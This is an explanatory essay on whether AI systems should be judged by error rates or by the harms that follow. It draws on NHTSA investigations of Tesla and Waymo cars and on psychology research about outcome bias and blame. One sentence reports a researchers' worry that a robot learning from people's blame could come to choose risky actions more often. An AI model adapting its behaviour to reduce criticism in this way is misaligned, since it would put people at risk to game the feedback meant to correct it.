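# Judging AI systems by error rates rather than by which errors happened to cause harm

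## How an error differs from the harm it causes

When an AI system makes a mistake, the people who assess it can respond to the mistake or to the harm that followed. Outcome-based assessment judges the system, or the company behind it, by that harm. Process-based assessment judges by how often the system errs, or by the care people took in designing, testing and using it, regardless of the harm. Incident reviewers, evaluators of AI models, regulators and courts all have to choose between these approaches or combine them. The choice matters because the same mistake can go unnoticed in one case and kill someone in another.

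Suppose a driverless car misreads a red light at three in the morning and drives through an empty crossing. A few hours later, a second car with the same software misreads the same light and hits a cyclist. The software made the same error both times, and only the traffic was different.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver at all times. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints and one media report about cars that allegedly failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully or misread the signal. It also lists six crashes, four of which caused injuries, in which a Tesla using the system entered a junction against a red light and collided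 with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the problem may be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. The full investigation, which also covers wrong-way driving and improper lane use, opened with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In the other 44 incidents, a car allegedly made a driving error but nobody reported a crash.

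### Care, error and harm

A reviewer of such a case can judge the care the maker took, the error, or the harm. Care concerns the engineers' conduct, such as how many junctions they tested and whether they knew of the fault but released the software anyway. An *error* is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard, whether or not it causes harm. For the car, the standard is the rule about red lights. *Harm* is actual damage to people, property or rights.

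Errors without harm are easy to find. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The car still fell short of the standard set by Texas law, even though the wrong answer came from a person. If "the system" means the car together with the people who advise it, the system erred.

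Harm can also occur without a clear error. Eleven days later, another Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators want to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The injury alone does not show whether the car made an error. That depends largely on the standard investigators choose, since a car can keep to the posted speed limit and still go faster than a careful driver would on that street at that time.

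Harm without an error also occurs outside driving. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Mia Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorts cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. Hoffmann separates "AI failures", where a system malfunctions or produces wrong or biased output, from "integration harm", where it works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. In one example of integration harm, a shopping site's search engine promoted products containing vaccine misinformation while surfacing popular and relevant items as intended.

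A maker can also follow the best available practice and still release an AI system that errs. Hoffmann argues that a failure in ordinary use means either that existing methods of testing and risk management are not yet good enough, or that the developer or user did not apply them properly, or both. Only failing to apply them properly is a lapse in care. Hoffmann expects some failures even under strong regulation and rigorous standards.

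The term "process-based" covers two different proposals, one to judge a system's performance by its error rate over many uses and the other to judge how carefully its developer acted. Suppose one company spends a year testing a system for a hard medical task, publishes the faults it could not remove, and ends up with one error in 1,000 uses. A second company releases an untested product for an easy task and gets one error in 10,000 uses. A reviewer of performance will prefer the second company's product, while a reviewer of conduct will think better of the first company. Both can make these judgments before asking whether anyone was harmed.

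A *near miss* is an error that could have caused serious harm but did not. Whether it "could have" depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. The car could not have hurt anyone at the empty crossing with the traffic exactly as it was, but it easily could have if we let the traffic vary as it does over an ordinary week. The second reading is more useful to anyone who wants to learn about the software, since other cars with the same fault will sooner or later reach that crossing at a busier hour.

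*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which includes near misses. The same red-light violation is therefore a hazard if it harms no one and an incident if it harms someone. Neither term means the same as "error", because an incident can arise from the use of a system that did not malfunction, and a hazard can lie in a system's design or training before it has produced any output.

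### From error rate to probability of harm

The *error rate* is the number of errors divided by *exposure*, which is the number of uses, miles or decisions in which an error could have occurred. The 58 Tesla incidents do not give a rate, because the count comes without the number of miles the cars drove on the system. The incidents also do not show how often an error ends in a crash, because most of the crash reports came through a federal order that requires companies to report, while a driver whose car rolls through a red light at an empty junction may never report it.

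Two months later, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), asking for the missing information. NHTSA defined the alleged defect as a response to signals, signs or lane markings that may amount to a traffic violation, or a failure to warn the driver adequately. The definition does not require a crash. NHTSA asked for the miles and vehicle-days with the system engaged (exposure), complaints and field reports (errors), and crashes, injuries and deaths (harm). It also asked for every relevant test, analysis and design change, which is evidence of care. For each crash, it asked whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

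That last request concerns the step between error and harm, which the basic formula sets out:

probability of harm per use = error rate × probability of harm given an error

Multiplying the probability of harm per use by the number of uses gives the number of harmful events to expect. *Expected harm* also accounts for severity. It is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the kinds of error, so a scraped bumper counts for less than a death.

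The second factor in the formula depends partly on luck and partly on people's choices. OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. Whoever chose the site had some control over that. Similarly, a car maker cannot decide who steps into the road, but it does decide how fast the car approaches a junction, how early the driver gets a warning and in which cities the system runs. It is sensible for a maker to put an error-prone system where its errors do little damage, but judging the maker by error rate alone gives it no credit for doing so.

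Engineers do not always estimate the two factors separately. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a thread on a forum for regulatory professionals, an anonymous poster wrote that for medical devices one can estimate both the probability of a hazardous situation and the probability that it leads to harm, or estimate a single combined probability. The poster thought the single number was the convention. It is simpler, but someone who sees only the combined number cannot tell a reliable device in a dangerous setting from an unreliable device in a safer one.

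The formula counts only harm caused by errors. A complete version would add the probability that a use contains no error, multiplied by the probability of harm in such a use. For a system whose harm is mostly integration harm, this term could make up nearly the whole total, and reducing the error rate would then prevent little harm.

### What a count of harms can miss

Suppose two systems do the same job. System A errs once in 1,000 uses and system B once in 10,000. Each handles 100,000 uses, and one in 100 of each system's errors hurts someone. A's probability of harm per use is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, so over its 100,000 uses it should cause one harm on average, while B should cause 0.1.

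These are averages, but a reviewer sees only what happened. If the uses are independent, A has about a 37% chance of harming no one in 100,000 uses (0.99999 to the power of 100,000), and B has about a 90% chance. Multiplying these figures and their complements gives the probabilities of the four possible outcomes.

| Ending | Probability | What a reviewer who counts only harms concludes |
|---|---|---|
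| Neither system hurts anyone | about 33% | The two are equally safe |
| Only A hurts someone | about 57% | B is safer |
| Only B hurts someone | about 3.5% | A is safer |
| Both hurt someone | about 6% | It depends on the numbers; most often one each, so a tie |

The reviewer ranks the systems correctly about 60% of the time. In a third of cases the file is empty, so the reviewer misses a tenfold difference in reliability. Occasionally, by chance, only the better system has injured somebody, so the reviewer recommends the worse one.

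A colleague who counted errors would have found about 100 for A and 10 for B, and would almost never rank A and B wrongly. But that colleague would need to see all the errors, including the 99 in every 100 that hurt nobody, which people seldom record. The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that grab attention. These figures also depend on errors being independent, but copies of the same software tend to fail in the same places, as the Joppa junction suggests. Such clustering makes any count less reliable.

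Counting harms also works eventually, but only after the two systems have hurt about 110 people. After ten million uses each, A should have caused about 100 harms and B about 10, and these counts are as informative as the error counts were after 100,000 uses.

A system with a lower error rate can still cause more harm. In the example above, both systems had the same chance of harm per error. But if A steers a slow delivery cart, its errors might hurt someone once in 1,000 times, while if B steers a lorry, its errors might do so once in 10. The probability of harm per use would then be one in a million for A and one in 100,000 for B. B would cause ten times as many harms as A despite making a tenth as many errors. Error rates are therefore a reliable way to compare safety only when the systems' errors are about equally dangerous, or when the rates are weighted for severity.

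### Where the question arises

An incident reviewer has to decide which events to investigate and how thoroughly. The National Transportation Safety Board chose to investigate the Austin school bus incident although there was no crash; many organisations would not have. Reviewers also usually know the outcome before they begin, and people tend to rate the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

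Evaluators, who test systems before release or on benchmark tasks, can measure many errors but often know little about what harm those errors would cause. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and 25% assessed how users and outputs interact (a measure could fall into more than one group). Many had little connection to the settings where people experience harm and came with no guidance on what score should cause concern.

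An error rate can also depend on outcomes if they determine which decisions are marked correct. In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) considers an insurer's AI system that decides which claims need a specialist. If the insurer marks each decision by whether the claim later settled quietly, a poor decision can count as correct through good luck, and a reasonable one can count as an error through bad luck. The error rate then partly reflects luck, although it appears to measure the decision process.

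Regulators have difficulty deciding when to step in, and on what evidence. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for the software fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses, having finished the update on November 17. In November 2026 NHTSA acted on repeated errors by opening a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents reported during its investigation came after the update. Those incidents show that the cars kept passing stopped buses, but without the miles driven before and after the update, they don't show whether the rate fell. Some of the later cases may also have causes that a software update would not fix. For example, the Austin car passed the bus eight weeks after the update because a human gave it a wrong answer.

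Courts mostly see cases in which somebody was hurt. Under negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took care. Two companies that skipped the same test can therefore owe very different amounts, depending on whether their systems happened to hurt anyone. Philosophers call the same pattern in blame moral luck, and disagree about whether people who acted alike can deserve different treatment. There is also a practical legal choice between leaving the careless but lucky company to regulators and holding it accountable in some way before it causes harm.

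## How knowing the outcome changes a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers usually know how an incident ended before they start judging the decisions behind it. Psychologists test the effect of this knowledge by describing the same decision with different endings and comparing how people rate it. People tend to judge the decision more harshly when it ended badly. Professionals often do too, although the evidence on judges is mixed.

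Two biases can produce this result. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how probable or foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how an episode had ended and asking what probability someone without that knowledge would have given the ending. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who had not been told the ending. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to let the outcome affect one's rating of the decision itself, and it counts as a bias only when the outcome adds no relevant information.

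Suppose a driverless car kills a cyclist, and its maker had correctly estimated that such a crash would happen once in a hundred million miles. A reviewer who insists that the risk was obviously much higher shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the estimate, but thinks worse of the decision to release the car than if the cyclist had lived, shows outcome bias. Good evidence about the true risk can correct hindsight bias but not outcome bias, because the second reviewer already has the risk right.

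### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, accepted that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know everything the decision-maker knew. To isolate outcome bias, they therefore gave participants all the relevant information, including the probability of each result.

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has made him give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with his travel and recreation. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the surgery. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies from it.

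Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated this and other medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to judge the decision itself and the thinking that went into it. The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the average gap was 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9% and the same in 46%. The true effect may have been larger, because each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

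Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven showed outcome bias anyway, and so did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

The students may have blamed the physician for clumsy surgery. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the physician had no say over who did it. Even after leaving out the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome was relevant, they found that ratings were 2.9 points higher after good outcomes, on a scale from −30 to 30. The students also predicted that the luckier physicians would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points out of 100. The differences are small, but Baron and Hershey had asked the students to rate competence as if patients would use the ratings to choose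 a doctor.

Students judging the medical cases might also have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 students judge gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on the same 60-point range when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. When he took the safe $200, they rated his choice higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if they learned that it would have won (9.3).

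The last experiment tested whether the outcome would sway people more than the quality of the reasoning. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was betting on their behalf, and that each of them would get $20 if a card came up red. The classmate bet once on a mystery deck, with an unknown mix of colours, and then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Drawing red from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and drawing black is a reason to leave, so a classmate who switched after losing was reasoning better than one who switched after winning. But when the classmate won both bets, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

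Baron and Hershey thought attention partly explained the effect, because a death during surgery makes the risk of death stand out as an argument against operating. They asked 41 students to rate the importance of each argument. The ratings shifted with the outcome in this way for physicians' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so attention cannot explain the whole effect.

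Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with a much larger group, recruited online, and analysed answers from 692 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or repeat an earlier answer. Before giving a rating, participants had to answer questions correctly about who made the decision, how the operation ended and what percentage of patients die from it.

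The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Participants thought about equally well of physicians and patients after a success, but they were harder on physicians after a failure. Aiyer and colleagues report the gap between success and failure as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. It was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

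The replication leaves some doubt about whether participants were making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey's students mostly said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count, and the average answer in every group was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some people may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which any good decision has to weigh. Others may simply disagree with Baron and Hershey. The 44 still rated successful decisions higher, with a *d* of 0.64, so at least they did something they thought they should not do. For everyone else, calling the effect a bias depends on Baron and Hershey's argument that an outcome cannot make a decision better or worse if the person making it did not know the outcome.

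Aiyer and colleagues did not include a group that read the case without an ending, so their results cannot show whether success makes a decision look better, failure makes it look worse, or both.

### Jurors, judges and insolvency lawyers

*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier research on people whose judgements of others have real consequences. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked prospective jurors about precautions against a possible flood. Those who didn't know whether a flood would follow found the precautions largely appropriate, while those who knew that one had followed found them insufficient. For a court, this is the difference between reasonable care and negligence, although the precautions were the same.

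Expertise does not seem to reduce hindsight bias much. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found no apparent difference between experts and other people. They also cite Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991), who had anaesthetists rate identical care that led to either temporary or permanent injury.

The findings on judges are mixed. Several studies have found hindsight bias among them, including one by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) on judges' assessments of negligence. But Andrew Wistrich and colleagues (2005) found that judges could ignore inadmissible knowledge of the outcome when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, and Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi (1998) found that judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors. Strohmaier and colleagues add that studies of legal professionals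 are scarce and generally too small to detect modest effects.

Their own two studies are much larger. They recruited 1,729 professionals through international associations of insolvency specialists and analysed answers from 1,469, after excluding people who went through the case too fast to have read it. Most were lawyers, insolvency practitioners, accountants and turnaround consultants, and more than four in five said they investigated or decided questions of liability in their work. Few were judges, so the results apply more to the people who build a case against a director than to those who rule on it.

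All participants read about a listed company in financial trouble. Its new chief executive proposes a rescue plan that shareholders consider very risky. In the first study, half the participants read only this, while the others also read that the company went bankrupt, its staff lost their jobs and several suppliers collapsed. Those who knew of the bankruptcy rated the plan worse (6.19 against 4.83 on an 11-point scale where higher meant worse) and held the chief executive more legally responsible (2.82 against 2.39 on a seven-point scale).

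Knowing about the bankruptcy affected estimates of the risk less than ratings of the plan. Strohmaier and colleagues asked participants who knew about the bankruptcy to ignore it and say how likely it had been when the chief executive presented the plan. They answered 52%, compared with 48% among participants who did not know the outcome (*d* = 0.20). Ratings of the plan differed by about 0.66 standard deviations. Because the risk estimates differed so little, hindsight bias alone is unlikely to explain why the professionals who knew the outcome thought worse of the plan.

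The second study added a version in which the plan saved the company. On a seven-point scale where higher again meant worse, participants rated the plan 4.46 when the company went bankrupt, 3.63 when they were given no outcome and 2.53 when the plan saved the company. Failure made the plan look worse to these professionals, and success made it look better. A reviewer who studies only disasters will therefore miss the undeserved credit that risky decisions get when they happen to work.

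Participants who knew the ending also judged it more likely, at 42% rather than 34% for the bankruptcy and 31% rather than 24% for the rescue. This time, however, knowing the ending did not change how much legal responsibility they assigned (3.32 against 3.28). That could mean that lawyers keep the legal question separate from their view of the plan. But the comparison was weaker than before, because participants in the group without an ending had to read about the bankruptcy as a hypothetical event before they answered. Strohmaier and colleagues had also dropped a question about negligence. Together, the two studies are firm evidence that outcomes affect how professionals rate a decision, but they leave it unclear whether outcomes affect findings of liability.

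### From a bad outcome to blame

Blaming someone involves more than rating their decision poorly. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants to study how an outcome leads to blame. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has put up flood protection since then, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses overnight, killing a worker and his two children.

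Participants rated how likely a flood objectively was, whether the farmer had good reasons to believe there would be none, whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (Kneer and Skoczeń's measure of negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. The flood raised every rating, with a *d* of 0.66 for objective probability, 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

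To see how these ratings fit together, Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one thing's effect on another runs through a third. The results suggest the following chain:

1. People who learn about the flood think that it was more probable, and that the farmer had weaker reasons to rule it out.
2. Since she appears to have ignored a larger risk, they consider her more negligent.
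3. Since she appears more negligent, they blame her more.

Once the analysis accounted for the farmer's reasons and her negligence, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. People's reasoning here is mostly sound, since ignoring a large risk is more negligent than ignoring a small one, and a negligent person deserves more blame than a careful one. Their mistake is to start by treating the flood as proof that a flood was likely. This error is hard to spot in a written review because a reviewer who starts with an inflated probability can argue correctly from there to an unfair verdict.

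Kneer and Skoczeń also tested whether people would endorse the effect when they reflected on it. They showed 84 participants two farmers side by side, identical except that one had a flood. About four in five gave the two farmers probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and about as many judged them equally negligent. A smaller majority blamed them equally. Only 49% thought they deserved the same punishment. In a second story, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction on a usually deserted road, and either meets no one or injures another driver. When participants saw both endings, 86% blamed the two drivers equally, but again only 48% would have punished them equally. Most people seem to think luck should not affect blame, as Kneer and Machery had found earlier, while about half think it may affect punishment.

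Mediation analysis cannot establish which judgement a person makes first. According to Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people react to a bad outcome by blaming someone, and then raise their estimates of negligence to justify the blame. Both this model and Kneer and Skoczeń's account predict that blame and perceived negligence will rise together. They always asked participants about probability first and blame last, which suits their account.

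One result from Strohmaier and colleagues fits Alicke's model. They measured how strongly the insolvency professionals believed in free will, because earlier research had linked this belief to a stronger wish to punish. In the first study, the bankruptcy lowered the rating of the rescue plan by 1.79 points among strong believers and 0.95 points among weak ones. In the second study, they found a similar difference after a bankruptcy but none after a rescue, when there was nobody to punish. This suggests that a wish to blame can affect how people judge a decision, although belief in free will is only an indirect sign of that wish.

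A more direct test is to change what people believe about the risk and see whether the blame they assign changes too. If people decide on blame first and justify it afterwards, giving them a reliable figure for the risk should make little difference to how much they blame.

### Three remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń tried to weaken the effect in three ways, using both the flood and junction stories. They asked some participants to estimate the probability of harm before they learned the ending. They gave others two possible endings, one harmless and one harmful, then said which had happened. Others read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table gives the outcome's remaining effect in the flood story, as Cohen's *d*.

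| What participants received | Objective probability | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending and no remedy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| A request to estimate the risk before the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert's figure of 5% | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

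Asking people for an estimate before they learned the outcome helped least. In Kneer and Skoczeń's combined data from both stories, it did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on judgements of objective probability, negligence or blame. This is disappointing for review procedures, because writing down an estimate in advance seems like an obvious safeguard. People apparently revise their estimate once they know what happened, even though they gave it only minutes earlier.

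Describing both endings worked much better. It roughly halved the outcome's effect on blame and cut its effect on punishment by almost two-thirds, compared with effects of 0.94 and 1.22 in a group that read only one ending. In the junction story, the effect on blame disappeared. Incident reports could use the same method with little extra work. If a car ran a red light and hit someone, the report could also describe the same manoeuvre at an empty junction, and reviewers could say what they would have concluded in that case.

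Kneer and Skoczeń consider the expert's figure the most effective remedy. It removed the significant differences in perceived probability and negligence, and cut the effects on blame and punishment by about half. This supports their chain over Alicke's model, since blame fell when perceived risk did. But some effect on blame remained, so perceived risk does not explain all of it. More than half of the participants still put the objective probability above 5% after an expert had told them otherwise, so a clearer presentation might have worked even better.

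This remedy depends on the figure being accurate. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose experts carefully because an expert's estimate has so much influence. Their experiment stipulated the number, but a real expert normally gives evidence after the accident, knows what happened, and may be as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else. For an AI system, a developer or evaluator may have measured the error rate before the incident. The outcome cannot have influenced that measurement, though it may be wrong for other reasons, such as tests that were too easy.

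Even when people know the probability, the outcome can still sway some kinds of judgment. Participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues had just confirmed that they knew the 8% death rate when they rated the bypass decision, yet the outcome moved their ratings of the physician by more than a standard deviation. Kneer and Skoczeń asked whether someone was negligent or blameworthy, while Aiyer and colleagues asked whether a decision was correct. People may find it easier to ignore the outcome when judging what someone should have known than when judging a choice overall. If so, reviewers will do better with specific questions, such as whether the developer had evidence of the fault, than with a general request to grade the release decision.

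### Blame and punishment

Many experiments on this subject don't tell participants how careful the person was, which a real investigation would try to establish. Nobes and Martin, in *They Should Have Known Better*, examined what happens when participants know. They used a story about a driver called Cynthia, whose younger brother asks her to drive through a huge pile of leaves at the side of the road. She does, and feels two bumps. In one version she has driven over some sticks, and in the other she has killed two children who were hiding in the leaves. The 343 participants in the first study read that Cynthia was not negligent, negligent or reckless, or read nothing about how careful she was. A second study, with 341 participants, dropped the reckless version.

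Nobes and Martin report their results as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's ratings that one factor accounts for, excluding the variation that other factors account for. On this measure, the children's deaths accounted for only 2% of the variation in blame in the first study and 7% in the second, while Cynthia's level of care accounted for 31% and 48%. In Kneer and Skoczëń's flood story, which didn't describe the farmer as careful or careless, the outcome's effect on blame corresponds to about 11%.

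Participants who were told nothing about Cynthia's care judged her about as negligent as those who were told she was negligent. So if an incident report describes an injury in detail but leaves out the developer's precautions, readers are likely to assume there were none. Describing the precautions does not fully solve the problem, because participants judged Cynthia somewhat more negligent when the children died, whatever the story said about her care.

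Punishment followed a different pattern, with the outcome accounting for 56% of the variation in the first study and 55% in the second. When Cynthia was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, four of 84 participants in the first study wanted to send her to jail. When she was not negligent but the children died, 14 of 41 did. When she was negligent or reckless and the children died, 71 of 89 did. Most people seem to have followed the rule that severe punishment requires both carelessness and harm.

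*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports experiments based on a story about a man called Garmess. He hears noises at home and finds a stranger in his daughter's bedroom. In the first experiment, with 300 participants, Garmess kills the stranger with a gun or a baseball bat. The stranger turns out to be either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. The victim's identity accounted for 4% of the variation in blame and 15% of the variation in punishment. Participants thought Garmess was more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, and this difference explained almost all of the extra punishment.

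The contrast between these outcomes was weak because the stranger died in both. In a second experiment, with 241 participants, the burglar escaped unharmed while the boyfriend still died. Nobes and colleagues also included a version in which Garmess had no weapon and only called out, which startled the stranger and made him fall down the stairs. In that version, where Garmess had acted with reasonable care, the outcome made no significant difference to blame, punishment or perceived negligence.

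When Garmess carried a gun, however, the outcome accounted for 31% of the variation in blame and 56% of the variation in punishment. Outcome effects on blame can therefore be large when someone has plainly taken a risk and the outcomes compared are a death and no harm at all. Much of the effect again came through perceived negligence, because participants thought that firing a gun was more negligent when it killed the boyfriend than when the burglar got away. Even when people are told what someone did, they still have to judge how careless it was, and the outcome can influence that judgement.

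Other research gives some support to both sides. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt (2000), which found a weak average correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. But Philip Mazzocco and colleagues (2004), who also tested a version with an unarmed Garmess, found that people blamed him slightly more when the victim was innocent. Only about 80 participants read the unarmed version in the later experiment, too few to rule out an effect that small.

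Nobes and colleagues also question whether it is always a mistake to rate someone as more negligent after a bad outcome, since an accident may be some evidence of carelessness when the facts are incomplete. That argument is weaker for the flood story, because people who saw both endings mostly agreed that the two farmers had run the same risk.

A reviewer who knows how carefully a developer tested its system, and what error rate the tests found, should be able to rely less on the outcome when judging the developer's conduct. But the same information is unlikely to persuade people to punish a careless developer whose system has hurt nobody. In the leaf-pile and intruder stories, participants often considered the lucky person negligent and blameworthy but still chose little or no punishment.

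## How people and language models judge failures by machines

In the experiments described so far, people judged other people. When a machine's decision turns out badly, people can blame the machine, blame the company that made it, or lose trust in the machine, meaning that they become less willing to rely on it. One reaction can occur without the others. For example, a passenger may think it makes no sense to blame a car and still refuse to ride in it again. Blame for the company matters most to regulators and courts, because companies pay the fines and damages. Few experiments measure that blame separately, and few change the outcome while keeping the machine's conduct the same.

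### The same conduct with and without harm

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Björn Meder and colleagues studied what people think a car should do when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. The car, driven by a human or a computer, can brake and stay in its lane, or swerve and risk hitting a bystander. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, describes the first of their two experiments, which used answers from 872 people. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and that of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown. People tended to prefer staying in lane even when both manoeuvres carried a 50% risk. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted a driverless car to stay in lane even with an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but they did not want the same of a human driver.

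In the second experiment, Meder and colleagues compared judgements of the same manoeuvre with and without a collision. A collision changed people's judgements far more when the car swerved than when it stayed in its lane. People seem to regard braking in lane as the normal response and to forgive it when it ends badly. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to make cars brake in lane even where swerving would cause less expected harm. But participants rated the manoeuvre, so the experiment does not show whether they would blame the car or its maker.

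Stuart and Kneer (2021) measured blame directly in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a rainy season diluted the fertiliser so much that nobody's health suffered, or the season was dry and many people became seriously ill.

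Jarvis's knowledge had the largest effect, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame. The outcome had no significant effect overall, but it affected blame in opposite directions for different agents. When Jarvis did not know about the pollution, participants blamed the employee and the subcontractor more if people fell ill. They blamed the robot less if people fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for this effect is weak. With about 43 people in each of the 12 groups, the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (*p* = 0.078).

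Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people who learn of real harm look for a human to hold responsible, and avoid blaming the robot because doing so might let that person escape responsibility. If so, harm would shift blame from the machine to its maker or owner. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they did not ask participants how much blame the robot's maker or the farming company deserved. They also worry that a robot that learns from people's blame might learn to choose risky actions more often if people criticised it less when those actions caused harm.

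*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a study by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents where the victim either survived or died. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and they assigned more blame when the accident was more severe. These results do not strictly conflict with Stuart and Kneer's, because Hong compared two degrees of harm while Stuart and Kneer compared harm with no harm. Still, it is unclear whether a worse outcome generally makes people blame a machine more or less.

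### Sharing blame with users and developers

Many AI systems work under human supervision, so an accident can involve two errors. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with a main driver and a second driver who could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story, so the experiments show how people divide blame after a death, but not whether the outcome affects their judgments.

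In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over. People mostly blamed the second driver, and blamed a machine in that role (an average rating of about 82 in the first study) about as much as a human (about 86). In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed it less than a fully autonomous car, which received an average rating of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a machine that drove under human supervision and 48.5 for one that supervised a human. The difference in blame between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

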